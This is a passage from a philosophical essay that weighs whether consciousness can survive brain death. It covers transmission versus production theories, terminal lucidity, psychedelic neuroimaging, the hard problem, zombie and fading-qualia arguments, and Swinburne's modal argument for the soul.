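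James's version avoids the absurdity because an organ doesn't only muffle the air passing through it but also gives it a pitch and a tone. In that case, though, the man's kindness came at least partly from his brain, and the theory gives no reason to think he would keep it without one. Even if a stub preserved his memory of having been kind, he might no longer be kind.

Broad proposed that a mind is a compound of a brain and some "psychic factor", neither of which is a mind by itself. On this view, the psychic factor might survive death, but the mind would not.

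### Where the two theories disagree

If transmission and production predict exactly the same observations, no observation can favour one over the other. James thought transmission better explained premonitions, apparitions and the knowledge shown by mediums, since such knowledge could already exist elsewhere and pass through when the brain's barrier was low. This is an advantage only if these things really happen. He also liked that transmission fit Gustav Fechner's idea of a threshold that bodily activity must cross before consciousness appears, but a brain that produces consciousness could also have such a threshold.

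Another test is whether losing brain function ever expands experience, as it sometimes should if the brain restricts consciousness. In their chapter "The Dualist's Dilemma", Augustine and Yonatan Fishman argue that on this view people with Alzheimer's should think more clearly as the disease destroys the filter, just as more water gets through as a dam comes down. In fact, their thinking gets worse. Augustine adds that the dependence thesis would have faced a serious problem if more complex brains had been associated with duller minds.

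A defender of the transmission theory can reply that brain damage degrades what gets through, just as a cracked lens gives a worse picture. This is closer to what James believed. He said the barrier is lowest "when the brain is in full activity" and that little gets through in heavy sleep. But if damage makes things worse and activity makes them better, the theory avoids refutation by Alzheimer's disease by predicting the same things as the production theory.

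Defenders of the transmission theory have pointed to two cases in which mental activity may increase while brain function is reduced: the return of lucidity in people close to death and the effect of psychedelic drugs.

### Lucidity shortly before death

Relatives and nurses sometimes describe a person with severe dementia who, after months without speaking sensibly, one day recognises the family, talks about the past and says goodbye, then dies soon afterwards. The biologist Michael Nahm named this terminal lucidity in 2009. A 2012 review by Nahm and colleagues drew on 83 reports from 250 years of writing. The patients included people with tumours, strokes, meningitis and schizophrenia as well as dementia.

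The largest collection on dementia comes from Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson, who in 2021 analysed 124 cases described by caregivers. In more than 80% of these, the caregiver reported a complete return of memory, orientation and speech. Most of the patients died within hours or days.

These figures describe the reported cases, but they don't show how often such cases happen. People are much more likely to report a moving farewell than an ordinary decline, and no one counted the patients who died without becoming lucid. A relative's impression that "Mum was completely herself again" is also a lenient test of memory. A. D. Macleod followed 100 deaths in a hospice and saw six patients rally in this way, but hospice patients do not usually have severe dementia.

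Lucid episodes may seem linked to death partly because people are more likely to remember the ones that came shortly before it. If a woman has a clear afternoon in March and dies in November, her family may not connect the two. Researchers have therefore started to use the broader term "paradoxical lucidity", which covers episodes at any time. Joan Griffin and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic surveyed family caregivers and reported in 2024 that many of the patients had lived for months after an episode. The US National Institute on Aging has funded studies that try to record episodes as they happen, using video and sometimes EEG. Such recordings would be much better evidence than recollections, which still make up most of what has been published.

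If the reports are broadly accurate, some people with dementia have kept abilities that the disease seemed to have destroyed. Other evidence suggests that this can happen. In 2016 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues activated labelled memory cells in mice with an early form of Alzheimer's-like disease and brought back memories the mice seemed to have lost. In people with severe brain injuries, the sleeping pill zolpidem occasionally restores speech or movement for an hour or two. In 2014 John Whyte and colleagues found 4 clear responders among 84 patients. The responders' injuries had not healed, so the pill must have allowed surviving tissue to work again.

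Nobody has shown what makes a dying person with dementia become lucid again. Suggestions include stress hormones and changes in medication. But any explanation has to allow that the brain was working during the episode, because a patient who chats about old times is using the parts that control speech. The transmission theory also requires those parts to recover, and if they have, it is less surprising that memory recovers too.

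Terminal lucidity is also not what we should expect from a failing filter. Damage to the filter would have to dim the mind for years and then have the opposite effect in the last few days. The production theory would be much harder to defend if a patient clearly recalled a great deal and a post-mortem then showed that the tissue needed for such recall was gone. The collections by Nahm and by Batthyány and Greyson contain no evidence of that kind. Terminal lucidity gives researchers good reason to study dementia, but for now it is only weak evidence for survival.

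### Brain activity under psychedelics

After taking mescaline, the novelist Aldous Huxley described the brain in *The Doors of Perception* (1954) as a "reducing valve" that lets through only a trickle of consciousness. He thought the drug had opened the valve. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues seemed to find some support for this idea. They injected 30 volunteers with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and scanned their brains with functional MRI. Blood flow and blood oxygen fell, especially in regions highly connected to the rest of the brain, and did not rise anywhere. Volunteers with the largest decreases tended to report the most intense effects.

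The researchers were surprised because in 1997 Franz Vollenweider and colleagues had found that psilocybin made the brain use more glucose. Supporters of the filter theory, including the idealist Bernardo Kastrup, took the new result as evidence that experience can grow richer as brain activity falls.

But blood flow is only an indirect measure of neural activity. Psilocybin acts on serotonin receptors, and serotonin also affects blood vessels, so the drug could change blood flow directly. In 2013 Suresh Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the brain's magnetic fields. They found weaker rhythms across much of the cortex. This doesn't necessarily mean that neurons were less active, because a rhythm also weakens when neurons fire just as much but stop firing together. The team's model of the data suggested that some cells had become more excitable.

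Later measurements mostly fit that picture:

- In 2016 Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that LSD increased blood flow to the visual cortex, and that the increase went with visual hallucinations.
- In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that brain signals under psilocybin, LSD and low doses of ketamine were more varied than in normal wakefulness.
- In 2023 Andres Ort and colleagues found that psilocybin made spontaneous brain activity more varied but left the perturbational complexity index about the same.
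- In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues scanned seven people repeatedly and found that psilocybin disrupted the usual synchrony between brain regions more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate.

Psychedelics seem to make brain activity less orderly, and whether they reduce it depends on what one measures. Even a real reduction would be only weak evidence against the view that the brain produces consciousness, because that view does not imply that more activity always means more experience. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, yet the person loses consciousness. Under propofol the brain becomes far quieter than under psilocybin, and most people report no experience. And if James was right that the most consciousness gets through when the brain is fully active, he should have expected psychedelics to increase brain activity, not reduce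 it.

### What the extra assumption costs

Carter holds that the effects of drugs, senility and brain damage fit the theory that the brain transmits consciousness as well as the theory that the brain produces it. Augustine and Fishman reply that defenders can make any theory fit the facts by adding assumptions, but that each added assumption makes the theory less probable.

They begin with the independence thesis on its own. If mind and brain are separate things that merely affect each other, the mind should be about as safe from brain damage as a drone's pilot is from damage to the drone. Someone who captured the drone could cut off its camera or disable its motor, but couldn't make the distant pilot forget how to do arithmetic by tinkering with its circuits. Brain damage can make a person forget how to do arithmetic. *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10*, a blog post about their chapter,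 describes a classroom exercise by Augustine that makes the same point. Students sort facts such as "injuring the brain injures the mind" by whether each would be more expected if minds need brains or if minds don't.

The exercise is an informal use of the likelihood ratio. Michael Sudduth (2024) notes in *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate* that Augustine relies on the same idea, calling it the Surprise Principle. Someone who believes consciousness is independent of the brain can predict the effects of brain damage equally well by adding that the brain transmits or shapes all human experience during life. Augustine calls the result a "dependence-looking independence thesis". He compares it to the idea that God made the world recently but made it look old in every respect.

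Some made-up numbers show how the price works. Let E be the evidence that experience varies closely with the brain, and suppose it has a probability of 0.95 if the dependence thesis is true. If the independence thesis is true, E has the same probability of 0.95 with the transmission assumption and only 0.01 without it. Suppose also that, given independence, the assumption itself has a probability of 0.05. Then

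P(E given independence) = (0.05 × 0.95) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.057

and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.057, or about 17 to 1 in favour of dependence. Someone who began with even odds would end up giving independence a chance of about 6%.

If we instead compare dependence directly with independence plus transmission, the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and Carter would be right that the evidence can't separate them. But independence plus transmission starts out with only a twentieth of the probability of independence as a whole, so it has the same disadvantage as before, now in the starting odds instead of the evidence.

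The whole argument depends on the 0.05. Augustine thinks that an added assumption can be likely only if researchers have tested and confirmed it, and nobody can test what a brain's owner will need after death. This is too strict, because a good philosophical argument could support an assumption that no experiment can check. But he can fairly ask for a reason to accept the assumption other than that it saves the theory.

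### Hasker and emergent dualism

The philosopher William Hasker says he has an argument of the right kind. He defends emergent dualism, the view that the soul is a real thing distinct from the brain but comes into existence through the activity of the brain and nervous system. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Soul-Body Dualism and Science* lists it as one kind of substance dualism, alongside the view that God creates each soul.

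In a review of *The Myth of an Afterlife*, the book that contains Augustine and Fishman's chapter, Hasker agrees that brain damage is a problem for Descartes's soul, which does its own thinking. He argues that it is not much of a problem for emergent dualism, the view that the brain generates and supports the soul. He debated this with Augustine in the comments under Piccinini's blog post *Dualism and the Afterlife*. When Augustine called emergent dualism another way of adding assumptions to fit the evidence, Hasker replied that he had first worked it out in 1974, for reasons that had little to do with brain damage or survival. He added that Karl Popper and Peter Unger had held similar views without believing in an afterlife.

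If the reasons for emergent dualism are good ones, they change the sum. Suppose they raise the probability of close dependence during life, given independence, from 0.05 to 0.8. Then

P(E given independence) = (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.762

and the ratio falls to about 1.25. Someone who began with even odds would still give independence a chance of about 44%. With these numbers, though, the ratio can never drop below 1. A good enough argument for emergent dualism could stop the effects of brain damage from counting against independence, but it could not turn them into evidence for it.

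Augustine doubted that a separate soul should be so vulnerable. He said that two distinct things that work in their own ways should be largely independent, even if they interact. If so, the drug PCP might distort what a person sees and hears but should not affect their moral judgment, yet it impairs that too.

Hasker answered that this was only a hunch about how closely two things can depend on each other. A mathematician is distinct from the computer she uses, yet a fault in its program can make her results wrong. The comparison shows that distinct things can share an error, but it leaves out the worrying part of Augustine's example, which is that an intoxicated person may have no unimpaired judgment with which to notice that anything is wrong, just as some patients with brain damage cannot tell that their arm is paralysed. The mathematician can look at an absurd answer and suspect the machine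 because she still has her own grasp of numbers. To match Augustine's example, she would have to do all her thinking on the computer, including her checking, and it would then be hard to say what she could do without it.

Hasker conceded that the evidence "does put pressure" on dualism, including his own version, though he did not think it decisive. The two men agreed to disagree about how much two things can depend on each other and still be distinct.

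Emergent dualism also supports survival less than the lower ratio suggests. If the soul ceases to exist when the brain dies, the dependence thesis is still true. Augustine quoted Hasker himself, who asked in 1983 how the mind, if the brain generates it, can "fail to perish with the brain."

Hasker answered that God might sustain the mind directly or give it a replacement brain. The second option gives up the independence thesis, since the mind would still need a brain, and becomes a form of resurrection. The first depends on whether there is a God who would do this. Augustine wanted to leave that question out and judge by the empirical evidence, as a geneticist would. Hasker thought this assumed atheism. A well-supported belief in God can justify giving survival higher starting odds, but the believer still has to count the evidence from the brain.

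## The argument from the unexplained nature of consciousness

Nobody can explain how a brain gives rise to experience. James used this fact only to defend the transmission theory, but some people draw a stronger conclusion from it. If we don't know how the brain gives rise to experience, they say, we aren't entitled to claim that experience ends when the brain does. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

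1. To be confident that experience ends with the brain, we would have to know that human experience can't occur without one.
2. We could know that only if we understood how brains give rise to experience.
3. Nobody understands this, and perhaps no physical explanation is possible.
4. So nobody is entitled to be confident that experience ends with the brain.

A lot of good philosophical work supports the claim that nobody understands how brains give rise to experience. The argument is weak where it assumes that we need this understanding before we can know that experience depends on the brain.

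### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how people focus their attention, report their own mental states or wake up. He thought these might take a century or two to solve, but we at least know what a solution would look like. Each concerns something the brain does, which we explain by finding the mechanism that does it.

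Biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who then still asked what made DNA a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene". Even if neuroscientists could explain exactly how a brain distinguishes red light from green and produces the spoken word "red", someone who understood all the terms could still ask why seeing red feels like anything.

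In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness. He concludes that no physical account can explain consciousness. If he is right, further discoveries about neurons won't explain it either, because they will only add to our knowledge of structure and function.

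One objection is that vitalists once thought no physical account could explain living things, and they were wrong. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as reproduction, and biochemists showed that they could. Nobody in the debate about consciousness doubts that neurons can perform the brain's functions. This is a good answer to anyone who only points to science's past successes, but it assumes that there is more to experience than function, which some physicalists deny.

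Joseph Levine had described much the same difficulty twelve years earlier and called it the explanatory gap. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Once we know how moving molecules push up the mercury in a thermometer and do everything else that heat does, nothing about heat is left to explain. The firing of C-fibres might similarly explain why people pull away from sharp objects, but it doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does.

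Levine did not conclude that physicalism is false. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres even if we can never see why. (According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work increasingly questions whether physicalism can close the gap.)

### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Your zombie twin would have the same brain as you, down to the last molecule, and would complain about the same toothache while feeling nothing. Chalmers uses zombies to argue against physicalism:

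1. Zombies are conceivable. Even on careful reflection, the idea contains no contradiction.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, though perhaps only in a universe with different laws of nature.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

An image from the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrates the third step. If God could have created every particle in our universe and still left it without consciousness, then God had to do something more to add consciousness. Chalmers does not believe zombies exist, and he thinks our world's laws of nature probably rule them out.

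Physicalists have attacked each of the first two steps. Daniel Dennett thought people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't tried hard enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* quotes his view that consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities" and not one separable thing. On this view, a being with all of those capacities would be conscious by definition. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject and so avoids the problem.

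Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people could conceive of water being something other than H2O, yet water could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain is likewise a brain process, and the two seem separate only because we know pain by feeling it and the brain by studying it. Kripke argued that this kind of comparison fails for pain. When we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. We can't say the same about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

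Frankish, in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*, tries to refute the zombie argument with a parallel one. He asks us to conceive of anti-zombies, physical duplicates of ourselves whose physical properties are enough by themselves to make them conscious. If everything conceivable is possible, then zombies and anti-zombies are both possible. But they can't both be, because the same physical facts would then guarantee consciousness and also fail to guarantee it. Chalmers's most promising reply is that anti-zombies are not really conceivable, but Dennett says the same about zombies. It is hard to see how either side could persuade the other, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, the arguments have become more sophisticated but not more persuasive.

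Even if there could be zombies, meaning working bodies without minds, it doesn't follow that a mind could exist without a working body, as surviving death would require. That conclusion needs a separate argument, such as the ones Descartes and Swinburne gave for the soul.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have not yet agreed on which brain processes accompany experience, let alone why any of them do. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) tested two leading theories against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it widely, which requires the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself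 as a unified whole. Its supporters expect this network to be mainly towards the back of the cortex.

Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors, or electrodes inside the skull.

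Both theories made predictions that the results didn't support. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers generally didn't find the second burst. They could also rarely tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, although the participants could see this clearly. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they didn't.

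*Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that poor measurement can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared. The researchers did not say that either theory had been refuted, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the results. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

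The science of consciousness is at an early stage, and even a clear win for one theory would have left the hard problem unsolved. Chalmers had already objected that an earlier version of workspace theory might explain which information is conscious, but not why broadcasting information should feel like anything. Still, the two theories differ over which features of a living brain matter for consciousness. A dead brain would meet neither theory's requirements, because its cells can no longer signal one another.

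### Knowing that one thing depends on another without knowing how

Whether experience ever occurs without a brain is a separate question from how a brain produces experience. People have often found out that one thing depends on another centuries before they could explain how.

Around 1660 Robert Boyle used an air pump to remove most of the air from a glass vessel. A candle inside soon went out, and small animals collapsed and died unless he quickly let the air back in. Boyle did not know what in air kept a flame burning or a mouse alive, and chemists did not discover oxygen until the 1770s. But he had excellent reason to expect the next candle to go out too. He could reasonably conclude that candles needed air without being able to explain how it kept them alight.

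Long before scientists discovered neurons, people knew that a blow to the head could knock someone out. Gennaro and Fishman remark that centuries ago, a person would much rather have injured a leg than their head.

Some dependences may never have a deeper explanation. Levine mentions the gravitational constant, which physicists measure but don't derive from anything more basic, yet we still expect a dropped plate to fall.

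Boyle could see that the flame was gone, but we have to judge whether someone else's experience has stopped from their behaviour, brain activity and later reports, which can mislead us. This is a reason for caution about the evidence that consciousness depends on the brain. It is separate from the hard problem, because better ways of detecting consciousness would help even if nobody ever explained it.

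Boyle's experiments also showed that gunpowder can burn in a vacuum. It can do so because the saltpetre in it supplies oxygen. Someone who had only watched candles might have wrongly concluded that all fire needs air, and would have needed some knowledge of how burning works to see the mistake. We don't know the mechanism of consciousness, so we too might be wrong about exactly what experience needs, which gives some support to belief in survival. But a candle still goes out in a vacuum, even though gunpowder burns there. To expect a person to survive death, we would need some reason to think that something else takes over the brain's role.

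### Psychophysical laws and fading qualia

If the zombie argument succeeds, consciousness is not physical. Chalmers concludes that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge, and that basic laws of nature connect it to physical processes. He compares this to nineteenth-century physics, where James Clerk Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and so treated electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic too.

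These psychophysical laws would determine which physical systems have experiences and what the experiences are like. Chalmers thinks that what matters is a system's organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, and not what the parts are made of. His argument for this, in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, begins with a man at a basketball game whose neurons someone replaces, one at a time, with silicon chips that do exactly the same jobs:

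1. Suppose that the robot at the end of this process, which behaves just like the man, has no experience.
2. Then somewhere along the way, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a rich field of experience. No known basic law of nature has a jump like that in it.
4. If it faded, there would be someone halfway along who sees a dull pink but sincerely insists that the players' shirts are bright red. He would be thinking as clearly as anyone, yet he would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
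5. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot probably has experience after all.

John Searle suggested that a person halfway through having his neurons replaced by chips might realise in horror that he was going blind while hearing his own voice say "I see a red object". Chalmers replies that something in the system would have to correspond to this thought, but nothing could, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

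The argument is not a proof, and Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks we can resist it, partly by appealing to vagueness. If consciousness is vague, some systems might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not. It would then be less clear what the halfway person was getting wrong.

If Chalmers is right, the argument gives dying people very little comfort. It allows for experience in something other than a brain, but only in something with the same organisation, and death destroys that organisation. He also notes that when we fall asleep, our experience fades as the brain's functioning changes. He finds fading implausible only when function stays the same, and death changes function about as much as anything could.

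The fading-qualia argument, though, shows only that the right organisation is enough for experience, not that experience needs it. A law that every burning match gives off heat wouldn't rule out heat from the sun. To conclude that experience ends at death, we also have to assume that the psychophysical laws are complete, so that nothing else in nature gives rise to human experience.

Chalmers comes closer to this with a principle he calls structural coherence. He says that in familiar cases, whenever someone has a conscious experience, their cognitive system contains matching information that they can use to control their behaviour. A dead brain has no information available to control behaviour. But the familiar cases all involve living people, so using the principle to rule out experience after death is also an inference from the living to the dead.

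The inference is reasonable, and Chalmers himself has not found a reason to expect survival. In a 2021 video quoted in *Philosopher: I Accept Dualism But Don't Believe in the Soul*, he told Kuhn that he would love to have an immortal soul because he wants to live forever. He could not rule out souls, but he saw no compelling evidence for them. "It looks like consciousness starts simple, it grows, it fades out," he said.

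His view also makes it hard to see how the dead could contact the living. He thinks that physical laws form a closed system and that psychophysical laws don't interfere with them. If so, a surviving consciousness could not move a medium's lips. Some dualists think that minds act on matter, but the zombie argument doesn't support that claim.

### How much the argument should raise the odds

Someone who loses confidence in physicalism should usually become a little more confident of survival, but how much depends on what they believe instead. Suppose a woman gives physicalism a 60% chance of being true, property dualism or panpsychism 30%, and souls or idealism 10%. She thinks the chance of personal survival is 0.1% if physicalism is true, 1% under property dualism or panpsychism and 30% under souls or idealism. These numbers are only illustrative. Her overall chance of survival is

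(0.60 × 0.001) + (0.30 × 0.01) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.0336

or about 3.4%. Now suppose the zombie argument impresses her so much that she halves her confidence in physicalism. She has 30 percentage points to move elsewhere.

| | Chance of survival if true | At first | If all 30 points go to property dualism or panpsychism | If the 30 points are shared in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0.1% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
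| Property dualism or panpsychism | 1% | 30% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Souls or idealism | 30% | 10% | 10% | 17.5% |
| **Overall chance of survival** | | **3.4%** | **3.6%** | **5.8%** |

If she moves all 30 points to property dualism or panpsychism, the probability she assigns to survival barely changes. If she divides them in proportion to her earlier confidence in the alternatives, it rises to 5.8%, but almost all of the increase comes from the extra 7.5 points for souls or idealism. Even if she gave up physicalism and divided all 60 points the same way, it would reach only about 8%.

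So she needs a reason to favour souls or idealism in particular, and the hard problem doesn't obviously provide one. The problem is how to explain experience in physical terms, and neither property dualism nor panpsychism needs a soul to answer it. Property dualism, for example, adds new properties and laws instead.

### Whether the laws might be incomplete

The believer's best reply is that she should also change the 1%. If nobody can explain why certain physical processes come with experience, nobody can work out the psychophysical laws from first principles. We have to infer them from the cases we can observe, and we might have missed some. Kuhn makes a modest version of this point on Closer To Truth, where he says integrated information theory highlights the mystery of consciousness and so leaves the door to survival "perhaps a crack more open".

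Levine gives the reply some support. Suppose we met aliens who winced and cried out when injured, but who had hydraulic valves where we have C-fibres. Levine argues that no observation could settle whether they felt pain as we do, since pain might be the firing of C-fibres alone or also the opening of valves. If we can't tell which physical states are painful, we should be less sure that we know the limits of experience in general.

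This is a fair reason to raise the 1% somewhat. If the woman moved all 30 points to property dualism or panpsychism and raised her chance of survival under those views to 5%, her overall chance would be about 6%. Far more of that increase would come from doubting that the laws are complete than from doubting physicalism.

But uncertainty about the laws doesn't all point towards survival. Experience might need more than we think, in which case the aliens would feel nothing. Levine's example is also about which of two working physical systems, the fibres or the valves, can feel pain. Finally, an undiscovered law that let the dead keep having experiences would need the same extra assumption as the transmission theory, that people stop needing their brains when they die. The hard problem gives no reason to believe this.

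### Why minds seem to persist

The argument may also persuade people because they already find it natural to think of minds as separate from bodies. Papineau (2011) argues that the whole impression of an explanatory gap comes from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true.

Psychologists have looked for such intuitions in what people say about the dead. In 2002 Jesse Bering told students a story about a man who dies in a car crash, then asked which capacities he still had. The students were more likely to say that his thoughts, emotions and desires continued than that he could still be hungry or taste anything. Even some students who had said that the mind ends at death gave answers that implied otherwise. One, for example, reportedly said the man would know he was dead because he would now see that there was no afterlife.

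Bering suggested that we imagine the dead still think because we can't simulate the absence of thought. We can more easily imagine not being hungry, because we often aren't. He and David Bjorklund later told children about a mouse that an alligator had eaten. Younger children were more likely than older ones to say that the mouse's mind still worked in some way, which suggests that children don't simply pick up the idea as they learn about religion.

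Other studies suggest that a story's setting strongly affects which abilities people attribute to the dead. In 2005 Paul Harris and Marta Giménez found that Spanish children were more likely to say that a dead person's mind and body still worked if the story mentioned a priest than if it mentioned a doctor. In Madagascar, Rita Astuti and Harris found that people attributed more abilities to a dead man when the story placed him in his family's tomb than when it described his corpse.

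In 2021 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues published a comparison of several societies with very different religious beliefs. People again said more often that mental states continued after death than that bodily ones did. But in every society, most participants mostly answered that both had stopped. This is evidence against the idea that all humans naturally assume the mind survives unless they learn otherwise. It doesn't conflict with surveys in which most people say they believe in an afterlife, because people can learn a belief that isn't their first intuition about a particular corpse.

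The answers are also open to interpretation. Someone who agrees that a dead man "still loves his wife" may mean only that he never stopped loving her while he was alive. These studies can't show whether the dead have experiences, since they measured only what living people think.

Explaining why people have an intuition doesn't show that it is false, but the intuition is poor evidence if people would have it whether or not it were true. We believe there are tables partly because tables reflect light into our eyes, so explaining that belief gives us no reason to doubt it. If Bering is right, though, we would imagine the dead as still thinking whether or not they were, so this intuition is almost no evidence for or against survival.

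Some evidence suggests that this kind of intuition can mislead us. In 2014 Natalie Emmons and Deborah Kelemen asked children in Ecuador about the time before they were conceived. Many said they had not had bodies yet but had already had feelings and wants.

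## Arguments for a soul that can exist without the body

The intuition that minds outlast bodies is poor evidence by itself, but some philosophers have tried to prove that people have souls. Their best-known arguments start from the claims that we can conceive of existing without a body, that the mind seems to have no parts, and that experience is unified.

### Descartes on thinking without a body

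Descartes noticed that he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he was thinking. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, his best-known modern defender, summarises the argument Descartes built on this, and Robinson (2021), in *The Revival of Substance Dualism*, quotes the summary. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. I am a substance (a thing that has properties), and I am thinking.
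2. It is conceivable that I am thinking and have no body.
3. It is not conceivable that I am thinking and do not exist.
4. So it is conceivable that I exist without a body.
5. So I am a soul, a substance whose essence is to think.

As in the zombie argument, "conceivable" means free of contradiction. Swinburne thinks the last step fails because Descartes might need either a body or a soul to exist, but not a soul in particular. Similarly, a village bakery could exist without a shop if it sold all its bread online, but that doesn't show that it already has a website.

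### Swinburne's version

Swinburne tried to close this gap in *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986). He restates the argument in *Dualism Intact* (Swinburne, 1996), using four statements:

- p: During 1984 I am alive and conscious.
- q: My body ceases to exist at the very end of that year.
- r: I already have a soul during 1984.
- s: I am still in existence the following year.

Let x stand for any statement about 1984 that is consistent with p and q, and let ◊ mean "it is logically possible that". The premises are:

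1. p
2. For every x, ◊(p and q and x and s)
3. Not ◊(p and q and not-r and s)

Swinburne's premises are that he is conscious, that he could survive the loss of his body whatever else was true in 1984, and that he could not survive it unless he already had a soul.

Suppose that a conscious person who is about to lose his body might have no soul. Then x can stand for "I have no soul", so by premise 2 he could survive without a soul. Premise 3 rules that out, so being conscious and about to lose one's body must guarantee having a soul. Losing a body at the last instant of December can hardly have given anyone a soul in June, so being conscious must be enough. Swinburne is conscious, so he has a soul.

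He supports premise 2 with a story in which someone goes on thinking after losing their body, and points out that the story seems to contain no contradiction. He supports premise 3 with a principle about all objects. A desk at three o'clock is the same desk that was there at two only if it still contains some of the same stuff. An oak can gradually replace all its atoms over the years, but a body that vanishes in an instant has no time to do so, so if the person continues, some other part of them must have continued.

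*Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2019) contains a shorter version. Swinburne says a person can conceive of their body suddenly ceasing to exist while they are thinking, but nothing could lose all its parts at once and continue to exist. He concludes that a person must have a part that isn't bodily. In *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?* (Swinburne, 2021) he extends this conclusion to anything that thinks or feels, so a conscious mouse would have a soul too.

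### Whether we know that it is possible

Most critics accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but dispute premise 2. *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism* (Alston and Smythe, 1994) lets x be "I am purely material in 1984". If a purely material thing can be conscious, premise 2 is then false, because such a thing would not survive the loss of its body. Anyone who uses premise 2 must therefore already have ruled out conscious beings without souls, which the argument was supposed to do.

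A physicalist can even run a parallel argument to the opposite conclusion:

1. It is conceivable that I am purely material.
2. Anything purely material is so by its nature and could not have been otherwise.
3. So I am purely material.

If I am purely material in any possible situation, then being material is my nature, and I am purely material in every situation, including the actual one. Swinburne can't easily reject this premise, since he also holds that what a thing consists of is part of its essence. A purely material self and a self that can exist without a body both seem conceivable, but at most one of them is possible, as with zombies and anti-zombies.

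Swinburne replies that no purely material thing could be conscious, so the physicalist's supposition contains a hidden contradiction. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who is surer that souls don't exist than that his premises are true, but says that every argument has this limitation. Hasker, although a dualist, thought the argument circular, because no reasonably well-informed person would accept premise 2 unless they already accepted the conclusion. Swinburne, in *The Modal Argument Is Not Circular*, answers that someone could accept premise 2 without accepting premise 3, or without ever understanding the conclusion. Even so, it is hard to see how that person would know that premise 2 was true.

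Rostalska and Urbaniak argue in *Swinburne's Modal Argument for the Existence of a Soul* (2009) that Swinburne's reply is unsatisfactory, but that weakening one premise gives a valid argument that the substitution does not affect. Any argument of this type still needs a premise about what is possible for me, and we have to know that the premise is true.

An idea can seem free of contradiction when it isn't. Mellor thinks he can imagine a greatest prime number, although he understands the proof that there isn't one. Robinson makes the related point that although someone with a mental life exactly like mine might have no body, it doesn't follow that I could be that person. If I say that I could be, for all I can tell, I am only describing my ignorance.

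Swinburne answers that anyone who can use the word "I" knows what it takes to be the person it refers to, whereas people before chemistry could use the word "water" without knowing what made something water. Robinson objects that this confuses knowing who I am with knowing what I am. If physicalism were true, I could still pick myself out without error, and I would be picking out a physical thing.

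Robinson makes the stronger case in this exchange, and he has no motive to reject immaterial minds, since he believes in them too. In his own argument for them, he asks whether the same body would have resulted if the sperm that produced a man called Jones had differed by a few molecules. There may be no better answer than "85% the same". But Jones can't sensibly suppose that 85% of him would have existed, so Robinson concludes that Jones, unlike his body, has no parts. A physicalist can reply that there may be no fact about whether Jones would have existed, however strongly he feels that there must be.

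### Whether a thing without parts can perish

Some philosophers have argued that the self can't die because it has no parts and so can't fall apart. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that compound things are liable to break apart. He thinks the soul more closely resembles things that are invisible and never change, so it should be the least likely to disperse at death.

A thing without parts might still vanish all at once. Moses Mendelssohn tried to rule this out in his *Phädon* (1767), a reworking of Plato's *Phaedo*. He argued that nature always works gradually, and that there is no halfway stage between existing and not existing. A compound thing can decay bit by bit, but a simple soul would have to vanish in an instant, which he held only a miracle could bring about.

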